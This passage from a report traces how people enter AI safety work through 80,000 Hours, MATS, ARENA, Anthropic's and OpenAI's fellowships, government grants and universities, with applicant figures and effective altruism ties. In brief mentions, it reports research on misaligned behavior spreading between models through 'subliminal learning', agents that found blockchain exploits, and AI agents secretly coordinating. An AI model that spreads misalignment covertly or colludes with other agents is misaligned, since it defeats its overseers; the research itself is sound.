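A critic could reasonably argue that the new names and descriptions hide a continuing link to effective altruism. MATS reports about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, about $20 million of it from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. Erwan still runs BlueDot, Kidd still runs MATS, and the programs have kept advertising on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yet a professional who reads only the programs' home pages might never learn of their connection to the movement. The title of a discussion paper by Gleiberman (2023), *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, reflects a similar suspicion of the movement itself.

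The leaders defend the new names by saying the old ones were no longer accurate. This is plainly true of a Swiss initiative that held its fellowship in London and of a "theory" program in which many people ran experiments. It is less clear that the old names no longer described the participants. Neither ERA nor Pivotal claimed in its announcement that its fellows no longer came from effective altruism, and a name change would be poor evidence for that claim.

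"Concealment" also seems too strong a word for facts that are so easy to find. The donation figures come from MATS's website, which lists donors with dates and amounts. Kidd says in his forum profile that he organized an effective altruist group, and ERA and Pivotal announced their new names on the same forum. Still, people outside the movement have to look for this information, which insiders come across without trying.

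The programs' behavior looks more like adjusting an introduction to suit the listener, which most organizations do. This becomes misleading when the listener would care about what was left out, as might well be true of a civil servant deciding whose account of AI risk to trust. BlueDot could answer much of this criticism by naming EA Cambridge in its timeline, as it did in its call for applications in the winter after FTX collapsed.

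## 2022 to 2026: 80,000 Hours as a route into the programs

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Its name refers to the length of a career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years), so it had no mention of effective altruism to drop. Someone can read about AI risk on its website, find a fellowship on its job board and talk to one of its advisers without attending an effective altruist meeting.

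### A career service changes its subject

Hindustan Times' *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z* names Benjamin Todd as the founder of 80,000 Hours and says he has spent 15 years advising people at the start of their careers. The organization was called High Impact Careers for about its first year, according to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*. It strongly emphasized "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income, but from about 2015 it favored jobs that address a problem directly, such as research and policy.

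In those years, 80,000 Hours openly counted recruits to effective altruism as one of its results. When it evaluated its impact, it found that for every two people who had changed their career plans, about one other person had first heard of effective altruism through its work and now supported the movement (80,000 Hours, 2014).

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but it kept advising people on many others. That changed on March 20, 2025, when Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that staff would put their "proactive effort" into AGI. He defined the new aim as "helping people work on safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". The organization thought AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, and wanted to act before governments had settled the laws on it.

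*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the version on 80,000 Hours' own website, adds that the organization would do less to build the effective altruism community and would hardly investigate careers unrelated to AI. It also says that the organization's values have not changed and that the principles of effective altruism "deeply informed" them. So 80,000 Hours gave up some of its work for the movement but kept the movement's way of choosing what to work on. The new focus has lasted, and all 12 of the latest posts in its *Archive*, from September 24 to November 30, 2026, are about AI.

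Less than two weeks after the announcement, 80,000 Hours separated from its parent charity, Effective Ventures. FTX's collapse had disrupted both organizations, because the head of 80,000 Hours had left to run Effective Ventures and never returned. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) expected the separation to bring greater legal, financial and "reputational independence". Coefficient Giving is still one of its biggest funders.

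### From a video to a headhunter

80,000 Hours reaches the most people through its articles and videos. Its website had 6.6 million visits in 2024. In 2025 the organization launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, and one of the channel's videos had passed 10 million views by May 2026, according to a hiring notice by Koehler.

Some of the articles are for people who assume they have nothing to offer. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* tells marketers, event planners and government staff how they could use their existing skills. Its author used to write and edit work on religion and medieval history.

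Other pieces refer people directly to a program. In the November 30, 2026 podcast episode *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez recommends courses like BlueDot's as a good place to start. She is speaking largely to effective altruists, asking listeners who work on problems such as malaria and factory farming to switch to AI and praising "this community" for going where it can have the most impact. The same course may therefore include people who have been in the movement for ten years and people who came to it after watching a YouTube video and have never heard of effective altruism.

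The 80,000 Hours job board lists about 5,000 vacancies a year and has a separate page of courses, fellowships and internships that build skills. In 2023 MATS named the board as one of its main advertising channels, along with word of mouth, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

People have to apply for a one-to-one call, in which an adviser talks through their uncertainties, recommends next steps and may introduce them to someone in the field. Advisers have also begun contacting people who haven't applied but could contribute to AI safety soon. Anyone can instead talk to an AI adviser that asks about their background and suggests roles and projects.

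In headhunting, a hiring manager describes a role, software searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a headhunter refines the list. This probably helps people leaving a fellowship more than people trying to enter one. In August 2026, De Santis advertised for someone to expand the database, partly through partnerships with fellowships, because about half the people who got the jobs had never been in it. Fellowships would then send people to 80,000 Hours as well as receive people from it.

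### One reader's route, as an illustration

Priya, a hypothetical software engineer, watches an AI in Context video that YouTube recommended. Some weeks later she searches for "AI safety career" and finds 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*. The description under the link advertises "free advice and job listings" and doesn't mention effective altruism. The site's menu lists effective altruism only as one of about 17 career paths.

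Priya applies for a call and doesn't get one. The AI advisor suggests a BlueDot course, which she takes in the evenings over six weeks. Another participant mentions ARENA. Priya then sees it on the job board, clicks the link and applies.

If Priya writes on the form that she heard about ARENA from a friend, nobody reading it will know that an effective altruist organization made the video, recommended the course and listed the bootcamp.

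### What 80,000 Hours counts

The review has complete yearly figures up to 2024:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advising | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies listed | 4,317 | 5,210 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 |
| Headhunting searches | Paused | 98 | 129 |

These numbers come from the organization's own systems, so few calls or applications should be missing, but they don't show what people did next. A person comparing 50 vacancies adds 50 clicks, while someone who reads about MATS on the job board and later goes directly to the MATS website may add none.

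80,000 Hours held about one call for every four applications in 2022 and one for every seven in 2024, partly because it raised its standard for accepting people. It planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, a slightly slower pace than in 2024. Headhunting has grown much faster. Staff ran 187 searches in one quarter of 2026, after software cut the human work on some searches from several hours to as little as five minutes.

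80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, including some who found volunteer projects or grants. It thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, because it often hears about them late or not at all.

To find more placements, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations and learned of about 181 new ones, according to its *Half-year update*. These may include people hired in earlier years, so the number isn't evidence that placements rose after 2024. Among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, job-board users made up about a fifth of the top candidates. The survey could have missed people whose employers didn't reply or didn't know how they had found the job.

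The update counts fellowships such as MATS as placements, but groups them with contract work, volunteering and scholarships, and gives no separate count for MATS, ARENA or BlueDot. At least some people therefore went from the job board to MATS, but the published totals don't show whether they made up a handful or a large share of a cohort.

By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 24 placements since 2023 in which its headhunting had made some difference. In 15 of them, the hiring organization chose someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. These 15 are the most convincing placements 80,000 Hours reports, because that test is demanding. The more recent figure, over 40 people placed since 2025, may use a looser test.

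In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 266 respondents had taken a different job or degree and thought there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without the organization. The count could therefore include people who would probably have made the same move anyway. The 266 also worked on many different problems, and staff judged only 19 of the cases to be among the most impressive.

None of these counts would capture the influence 80,000 Hours has through mentors. Between 2023 and mid-2025, it added Neel Nanda's career change to those it presents on its website. If its advice helped bring Nanda into the field, it also indirectly helped the MATS scholars he mentored, including any who had never visited the site.

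### Are its users effective altruists?

The best evidence is also from the 2022 survey, which 80,000 Hours summarized for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Of the respondents, 61% already knew about effective altruism when they first came across 80,000 Hours. Even among these mostly committed users, only 59% counted AI safety and policy among the most pressing problems, which means many had come for something else.

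In the summary, 12% of users who answered a question about how they first found the organization named a blog or website related to effective altruism, and 8% named a local group. However, a fault in the form seems to have caused many people to miss the question.

Respondents also rated their own engagement with the movement:

| Engagement with effective altruism | Share |
|---|---|
| High | 15% |
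| Considerable | 23% |
| Moderate | 34% |
| Mild | 24% |
| None | 4% |

The definitions counted use of 80,000 Hours as engagement with effective altruism, so it is nearly circular to conclude from them that 96% of users belong to the movement to some degree. Examples included spending about five hours on the website for mild engagement, subscribing to the podcast for moderate engagement, and applying for career coaching for considerable engagement. A software engineer who had read a few articles about AI could hardly choose "none". The upper three levels also mentioned using effective altruist principles in decisions, so they measured more than website use.

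The sample was also skewed. 80,000 Hours promoted the survey in its newsletter and podcast, on the Effective Altruism Forum, in effective altruist Facebook groups and by email to people who had applied for advising. It also bought some social media ads, but someone who had used the job board once was unlikely to see the survey or spend 20 minutes on it.

The responses also predate the turn to AGI and most of the $4.8 million that 80,000 Hours spent on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships from 2023 to mid-2025. Newsletter subscribers doubled between 2022 and 2024, so the share who already knew the movement has probably fallen. But the newcomers may not have gone on to fellowships. In 2025 the organization cut back the ads because they weren't attracting enough of its most promising users for the money.

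In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. That figure doesn't measure how many 80,000 Hours users became effective altruists, because *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited people who identified with effective altruism or were at least loosely engaged with it. If 1,000 people used the job board, and 50 of them joined the movement and credited 80,000 Hours, the survey would include those 50 and leave out the other 950.

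An applicant who names 80,000 Hours has therefore used an organization with effective altruist origins, funding and values. This is good evidence that the movement's institutions still help fill the programs, but poor evidence that the applicant belongs to the movement. Still, someone who has listened to 100 hours of the podcast has probably picked up some of the movement's ideas about which problems matter most.

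Programs could learn more by also asking applicants whether they had taken part in an effective altruist group or event before hearing of the program, and whether they consider themselves effective altruists. It would be best to ask after admission, when they no longer have a reason to guess which answer the selectors would prefer.

### Other career advisers

80,000 Hours is no longer the only career advising service of this kind. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received over 700 applications for its first cohort in 2026. In a post for rejected applicants, Jacob, one of the organizers, recommends free online advising from Successif, High Impact Professionals, Probably Good, SteadRise and 80,000 Hours, and lists ARENA, SPAR and BlueDot's career grants among other options.

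The list doesn't include the advisers' founders, and its publication on the Effective Altruism Forum doesn't mean that all of them have effective altruist origins. Of the three advisers new to this account, Probably Good has the clearest connection to effective altruism. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus in 2025, it named Probably Good as one of the organizations still serving people interested in other problems. An applicant who comes through Successif or High Impact Professionals is harder to classify because the adviser's origin would need checking first.

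Jacob also says the organizers decided to interview nearly every applicant who could clearly describe the field's priorities, and suggests learning these from LessWrong, the 80,000 Hours podcast or the AI Futures Project's scenarios. Listening to the podcast could therefore help someone get an interview even if they had found the workshop through LinkedIn.

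## 2023 to 2026: fellowships run by AI companies, governments and universities

A newcomer can now skip the older programs and apply to an AI company for a stipend and a mentor. Anthropic and OpenAI both run safety fellowships for outsiders. The British government employs safety researchers and funds academics, and some universities train doctoral students in the subject. Effective altruist groups created none of these routes, but the organizations that run them often share mentors, offices and recruiters with the older programs.

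### Anthropic's fellowship grows from a pilot to more than 200 people

Anthropic opened applications for a pilot fellowship in late 2024. It planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months from March 2025, pay each $2,100 a week, and set aside about $10,000 a month per fellow for computing and other research costs. The fellowship formalized the company's existing practice of working with outside collaborators. Its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with them in the previous year, and several of its staff had started out as collaborators.

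The fellows were not Anthropic employees. They could work from shared offices in Berkeley or London. They used open-source and other publicly available models, so they didn't need access to the company's secrets and could publish what they found. Anthropic designed the pilot mainly for mid-career technical professionals, though anyone could apply.

The program now lasts four months. The stipend is $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a UChicago notice for graduate students. That is roughly twice the $8,400 a month Constellation pays Astra fellows and more than two and a half times the latest MATS stipend, though MATS also covers housing and meals. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. The deadline for its January 2027 cohort was October 18. Applicants don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers,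 and past fellows have included physicists, mathematicians and cybersecurity specialists.

Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and develop the details with a mentor. In one project, fellows studied "subliminal learning". They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained another model on the numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behavior spread the same way, but only when both models came from the same base model. In another project, fellows built agents that found weaknesses in blockchain programs that a thief could have used to steal $4.6 million. One fellow's method for blocking new ways around a model's safeguards became an important part of Anthropic's protections.

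Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship. According to UChicago's notice, over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort did. The program may have become less productive as it grew, but recent fellows have also had less time to finish their papers. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to full-time safety jobs at Anthropic, so the fellowship also works as a long job trial, much like the MATS megastream Anthropic takes part in.

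### Constellation recruits for Anthropic

Constellation handled part of the admissions process for Anthropic's fellowship, managing the applications and interviews. It also ran the Berkeley office where fellows worked. In a job posting that was online in January 2026, Anthropic named Constellation as its "official recruiting partner" for the fellowship. Applicants who clicked Anthropic's link went to Constellation's website and received emails from its staff.

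Some of Constellation's program staff came from MATS, ERA or Pivotal, which weakens the contrast between company programs and the older ones. Anthropic set the research priorities and supplied the mentors, but people with experience in the older programs may have read the applications. The posting doesn't show how much Constellation influenced admissions.

The programs also share fellows and mentors. Alex Cloud, a former MATS fellow and mentor, was a lead author of the subliminal learning paper as an Anthropic fellow. Jacob Hilton, a co-author, wrote a deep learning curriculum that had helped shape ARENA. The paper counts as an Anthropic achievement, although Cloud had trained at MATS before the Anthropic fellowship.

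Judged by who founded it, the fellowship is a company program, but the company has ties to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round in 2021, Dustin Moskovitz took part in that round, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the next one. These investors were among the largest funders of effective altruist work. They don't choose fellows, but their early money helped build the company that now pays the stipends.

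USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) recommended the fellowship to engineering students who were about to graduate, and UChicago listed it for graduate students. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board has also advertised it. An engineering student can therefore find the fellowship through a careers newsletter without involvement in any effective altruist group, but the published totals don't show how many fellows came that way.

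Anthropic selects applicants mainly for research ability and programming skill. In 2024 it also wanted them to be motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Many people outside effective altruism would meet that condition, as they would ARENA's.

### OpenAI's fellowship and its timing

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, with applications due by May 3 and decisions by July 25. The pilot was to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows were to work with OpenAI mentors and produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. They would receive a monthly stipend, money for computing and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. Applicants had to name references, and OpenAI said it cared more about research ability and judgment than about credentials.

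OpenAI's fellowship has broader priorities than Anthropic's. They include ethics, privacy and robustness as well as severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents, and OpenAI invited social scientists as well as computer scientists to apply. Many academics who study these subjects have no particular interest in existential risk. Of the company safety fellowships, OpenAI's has the selection criteria that look least like those of an effective altruist program.

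OpenAI set out to attract a wider range of researchers to its Safety Fellowship, but it used some of the same intermediaries as Anthropic. Fellows who don't work remotely get desks at Constellation, and OpenAI told applicants to send questions to a Constellation address. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board also listed the fellowship.

Some critics doubted OpenAI's motives. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the company announced the program hours after an investigation described how it had dissolved its safety teams. OpenAI had closed its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. When the investigation's journalists asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing".

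The timing doesn't show that OpenAI created the fellowship in response, since arranging mentors and office space takes longer than a few hours. But the closures raise concern about whether the program will last. In December 2023, OpenAI offered graduate students a one-year superalignment fellowship worth $150,000. Five months later, the company dissolved the team behind the fellowship. A company can end a training program when its priorities change, and fellows have less protection than employees.

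The 2026 training pauses at the AI companies don't seem to have closed the fellowships. Anthropic kept recruiting through the autumn. Both companies had designed their safety fellowships for people without internal access, so a restriction on their most capable unreleased models would interrupt fewer fellows' projects than staff projects.

We found no comparable safety fellowship at Google DeepMind, but its researchers mentor newcomers through MATS. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS listed mentors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

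### Fellowships for professors and philosophers

In 2026 Anthropic began recruiting more senior people through its Residency, which is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and experienced engineers who want to move into AI research. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months, and Anthropic pays them at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. It doesn't require a background in machine learning and gives residents time to study it. The reasoning is that as AI models do more of the routine work, researchers will increasingly need to judge which problems are worth solving, and senior people from other fields have practice at that.

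The Residency is good evidence that a company can train outsiders without help from the older programs. A physics professor could go directly from a university to Anthropic and learn machine learning there. But the potential mentors include Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, so a professor who had never taken an effective altruist course could still learn about alignment from one of the people who taught the earliest ones.

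Some fellowships aren't mainly about safety. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* invites people in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law to test and improve how well Claude reasons about questions in their field. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that a parallel program for scientists and engineers had a pilot of more than 20 fellows earlier in 2026. These fellows build tests and training tasks to make Claude more capable. The main fellowship has also widened, and USC Viterbi lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems performance alongside safety and security. It is unclear whether Anthropic's total of more than 200 includes people in those tracks.

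| Program | Intended for | Length | Pay | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Technical people, including newcomers to safety | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Starts January 2027 |
| Anthropic Residency | Professors, founders and senior engineers | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000 to $500,000 a year, pro rata | Applications due November 22, 2026 |
| Anthropic STEM and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | Researchers, mostly with PhDs | 4 months | $100,000 to $167,000 in total | January 12 to May 8, 2027 |
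| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Researchers, engineers and practitioners outside OpenAI | About 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 |

The pay may pull people away from the older programs, and MATS has started to compete. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a MATS residency that lasts 6 to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 residents annually. Its advisors include staff from the same AI companies.

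### Government jobs and grants

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It mostly hires people who can already do the work, as civil servants on ordinary salaries, so it is more an employer than a training program. In 2024 it also announced grants of up to £200,000 for academics and other outside researchers studying how to protect society from AI's wider effects. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, with partners including Anthropic.

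Such a grant may be the least disruptive way for a university researcher to enter the field. An expert in cryptography can apply with colleagues and spend two years on an alignment problem while keeping the same job, without moving to Berkeley.

The government founded the institute, taxpayers pay for it, and ministers can close it, but its staff come from more mixed backgrounds. In 2025 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group that grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Alumni of MATS and Astra work there too. The institute also trains newcomers through MATS, whose *Summer 2026* lists it among the research groups that fellows could join. A fellow in that group has a government supervisor, but the program has effective altruist founders and the stipend comes mostly from Coefficient Giving.

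In the United States, some people enter government through fellowships run by outside organizations. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions two of them. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices and began without any link to effective altruism. The Horizon fellowship also makes placements in Washington, and its fellows can hold similar jobs in Congress, but one of its main funders has been Open Philanthropy, which is tied to the effective altruism movement.

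### Universities

The best-known university route is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. Its interns usually spend a few months on a research project with a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher there. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to help start CHAI, so even this route is not financially independent of effective altruism, although CHAI is older than BlueDot, MATS and ARENA and Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

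CHAI has also trained people who went on to run the newer institutions, such as Adam Gleave, who did a PhD there and now runs FAR AI. Gleave wanted academic labs to recruit people from outside effective altruism. CHAI is well placed to do this because it can draw on Berkeley's own computer science students, who would have been there anyway.

A doctorate takes four to six years, compared with four months for a company fellowship. It suits people who want to study a problem in depth, but a student who started in 2022 to work on that year's language models has had to change direction several times. Universities usually admit students for their academic record and research promise, and fund them through an adviser's grants or a teaching job. Few admissions committees would notice whether an applicant belonged to effective altruism.

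Outside foundations fund some of these students. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 awards from 240 applications, an acceptance rate of about 6%. Applications rose 35% from the first round in 2025. The fellows study how AI systems interact, including how agents might secretly coordinate. Because the foundation supports people who are already doing a doctorate, it probably does more to direct students towards a subject than to bring them into research.

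Workshops at machine learning conferences require the least of newcomers. A student with a finished experiment can submit a short paper, get reviews from strangers and present it to researchers who might later hire them. Workshops pay nothing and provide no mentor, so they mainly help people who already have a lab or can work alone. Effective altruists have also been involved in these workshops. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety with one of the original MATS organizers, helped organize a machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences.

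### Comparing places per year

The programs report their numbers over different periods, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Program | Places | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 | Summer 2026 cohort |
| ARENA | 55 | Two runs in 2025 |
| Pivotal | 38 | 2025 |
| SPAR (part-time and remote) | Over 500 expected | Latest round in 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 200 | Early 2025 to the second half of 2026 |
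| Anthropic STEM Fellows (not a safety program) | Over 20 | 2026 pilot |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not announced | 2026 pilot |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 14 | 2026 |

Anthropic's 200 fellows took part over 16 to 20 months, depending on when the company made the count. That comes to between 120 and 150 a year:

200 ÷ 20 × 12 = 120

200 ÷ 16 × 12 = 150

The program started with a pilot of at most 15 people, so its current rate is probably higher than either figure. MATS is also growing and now runs three cohorts a year. If each were as large as the summer 2026 cohort, MATS would have 360 places a year. One company's fellowship therefore takes about as many people each year as a single large MATS cohort, and is several times the size of Pivotal.

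### Are these routes rivals or a later step?

Anthropic's fellowship rivals the older programs in prestige. Larkin cites an estimate that it accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, while selective full-time programs generally accept 3% to 10%. The estimate is secondhand and implies only about 32 fellows, so it probably describes one cohort. A low acceptance rate is also an imperfect sign of quality, because a famous company that pays $3,850 a week will attract many applicants with little chance. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts Anthropic, OpenAI, MATS, Astra and CHAI in the same top tier for technical research. Its tiers were filled in with help from Claude and are described as "somewhat vibes based", but other people giving career advice would probably agree with its top tier.

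Companies can also offer fellows a job afterward, which the older programs can't do on their own. This gives someone who wants to work at Anthropic a reason to prefer four months with its staff to a bootcamp in London. If enough applicants make this choice, company fellowships will become the usual route into AI safety work, and the older programs will mostly train beginners and people who want to work outside these companies.

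The opposing argument is that the companies select people the older programs have already trained. An applicant who has finished ARENA and a MATS project can show working code, a paper and a reference from someone the mentors may know. A physicist with none of these can apply, but has to convince the same mentors through tests and interviews. Cloud's career fits this argument, and at least one other fellowship with effective altruist founders lists Anthropic's program among the places its alumni went next. On this view, Anthropic has added a well-paid step near the end of the older path rather than replacing it.

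Both arguments could be right about different people. Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from outside machine learning, and the Residency is for people who would never have applied to a student bootcamp. The early research fellows seem more likely to have come through the older programs, since few other people had alignment research experience in 2025. But the known careers are too few to show what is typical of 200 fellows.

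Adding up places doesn't settle it either, because one person can fill several. Suppose that MATS and Anthropic each had 120 fellows in a year, and 40 of Anthropic's had already done MATS. The two programs would report 240 places but would have trained 200 people. If 100 of Anthropic's fellows had already done MATS, the programs would still report 240 places, but they would have trained only 140 people, 20 of whom had not done MATS first.

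Anthropic and OpenAI could answer most of this by publishing the share of each cohort who had previously completed a course, bootcamp or fellowship, broken down by program. They should count 30-hour courses separately from three-month fellowships, since many applicants might take a short course only after deciding to apply. The same figures for rejected applicants would show whether earlier training improved a person's chances or was just common among all applicants. Constellation handled applications for Anthropic and helps run the OpenAI fellowship, so it may already have much of this information.

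## 2023 to 2026: where applicants and participants come from

Effective altruist channels were among the main sources of applicants in 2023. By the end of 2024, MATS was getting more applicants from posts on X than from 80,000 Hours. Programs publish too little for outsiders to work out what share of fellows came through the movement, though figures on applications, degrees and earlier experience provide some information.

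### Answers to "How did you hear about us?"

MATS and ERA have between them released three sets of answers:

| Program | Date | Who answered | Most common sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Spring 2023 | 381 people interested in the summer program | AI safety and effective altruist communities |
| ERA | Summer 2023 fellowship | Applicants (631 applications) | Personal connections and effective altruist sources |
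| MATS | Around the end of 2024 | Applicants in the latest round | Personal recommendations, then posts on X |

MATS published the 2023 answers as a chart and wrote that its scholars "generally come from AI safety and EA communities". But the chart counts people who were interested in the program, whether or not they got in. The 69 people MATS admitted that summer would have given only 18% of the responses even if all of them had filled in the form, so the chart could have looked much the same wherever they came from.

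The conclusion may still be right. MATS expected applicants to know the field about as well as a graduate of the Cambridge course, so the people it admitted were probably more likely than the average respondent to come from these communities.

A bigger problem is that MATS grouped the effective altruism and AI safety communities together, since a member of an AI safety Slack workspace may have no interest in effective altruism. MATS did not need to separate them because it was answering critics who feared that training programs would bring people into machine learning who would then make AI more powerful. It only had to show that its scholars already cared about safety.

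MATS also advertised its summer 2023 program on Twitter and got a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected somewhat weaker applicants from these sources, but had not seen a large influx from them while applications were still open.

ERA's figures are more useful because they cover both applicants and the fellows it chose. ERA received 631 applications from 556 people and accepted 31. It calculated how many fellows would have come from each source if acceptance rates were equal, and the actual numbers were fairly close. So selectors don't seem to have strongly favored applicants from the effective altruism movement. If the cohort contained many effective altruists, it was mostly because many had applied.

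With only 31 fellows, though, ERA could have missed a moderate preference. If acceptance rates were equal, a source that supplied 10% of applications would supply about three fellows, and chance could easily make that one or five. Fewer than half of the applications were for AI governance or technical AI safety. The rest were for subjects such as climate change, biosecurity and nuclear risk, and those applicants may have found ERA in different ways.

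Around the end of 2024, someone on LessWrong claimed that effective altruist clubs at universities had been the main way into alignment work for several years. Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, called this "quite wrong" from MATS's perspective. Only about 20% of scholars in the previous four or so cohorts had been undergraduates. In the latest round, MATS's largest sources of applicants were, in order:

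1. Personal recommendations
2. Posts on X
3. AI Safety Fundamentals courses, which BlueDot ran
4. LessWrong
5. 80,000 Hours
6. AI safety student groups

Neither effective altruist clubs nor the Effective Altruism Forum appeared on this list, although MATS named the forum as a main advertising channel in 2023. X ranked second, less than two years after MATS started to advertise there more widely. MATS was therefore probably reaching more people outside the movement than before.

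The change may be smaller than it looks. Kidd ranked the sources without giving percentages, so personal recommendations could, for example, account for 60% of applicants and posts on X for 10%. An applicant might also have joined an effective altruist club in 2021, taken BlueDot's course a year later and named only the course. Kidd's list is good evidence that not many people came to MATS directly from clubs in that round, but many applicants could still have started in one.

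BlueDot, ARENA, Pivotal and LASR Labs, which runs a research program in London, seem to have published nothing comparable. The three sets of answers come from only two programs, and the latest is almost two years old.

### MATS goes from accepting one in three to about one in twenty

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time anyone could apply. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of people who submitted the first stage of an application, and about 7% of those who finished every stage.

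*MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis of May 2026, is the only detailed source for the number of applications since 2024. Its page *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for MATS's sixth to tenth cohorts. The earlier figures come from MATS's own reports, including *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

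| Cohort | Applications | Admitted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Unknown | About 30 | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | 90 | About 8% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 878 | About 80 planned | About 9% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | About 100 | About 7% |
| Early 2026 (9.0) | 1,296 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | About 120 | About 5% |

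Some of the unsigned figures are consistent with other sources. A 7% acceptance rate on 1,454 applications gives about 100 people, which is plausible for a program that had 90 scholars a year earlier and 120 fellows a year later. Filling 120 places from 2,210 applicants gives a rate of 5.4%, close to the 5% in the *Roadmap*.

However, the jump to 2,210 may partly reflect a change in what counts as an application. Applicants used to answer questions set by each mentor, some of which took many hours. For summer 2026, they all began with a general application that MATS expected to take one to two hours, and the 2,210 seem to be everyone who completed it. The closest figure for summer 2025 would be the number who submitted the first stage:

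100 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 2,300

By that measure, MATS may have had about as many applicants in 2025 as in 2026. The evidence for longer-term growth is much stronger, because applications more than doubled between winter 2023–24 and summer 2024, before MATS introduced the central application.

MATS was also advertising more widely by then. When Kidd appeared on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, MATS was sponsoring the podcast to publicize its summer program. The show notes addressed "AI builders" and included a sign-up link specifically for listeners. MATS could use such a link to count how many people came from the show without relying on their memory, but the count would leave out listeners who later searched for MATS directly.

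Acceptance rates also varied widely between mentors. In winter 2023–24, one mentor accepted 2.6% of applicants and another accepted 33%. In the previous cohort, one mentor found nobody who met their standard.

ARENA's numbers have changed less. It chose 33 people from about 350 applicants in both autumn 2024 and spring 2025, an acceptance rate of about 9% each time. Five of those chosen in spring couldn't attend.

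### Did the people who got in already know the field?

Most of a pool of 2,210 applicants could be newcomers even if most of the 120 who get in are insiders. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, an unsigned MATS analysis, offers some evidence on this, reporting that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. It counts an applicant as "ranked" if at least one stream listed them as a preferred candidate, which includes some people who ended up on a waiting list.

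| | Applicants | Ranked by a stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had applied before | 567 | 86 | 15.2% |
| First-time applicants | 1,633 | 102 | 6.2% |

Returning applicants were a quarter of the MATS applicant pool but 46% of those ranked (86 of 188). This suggests that people often need a year or two around the field before they get in, and they could spend that time in effective altruist courses, groups and offices. Returning applicants are not necessarily effective altruists, however, since someone could have found MATS through X in 2024, been turned down and tried again.

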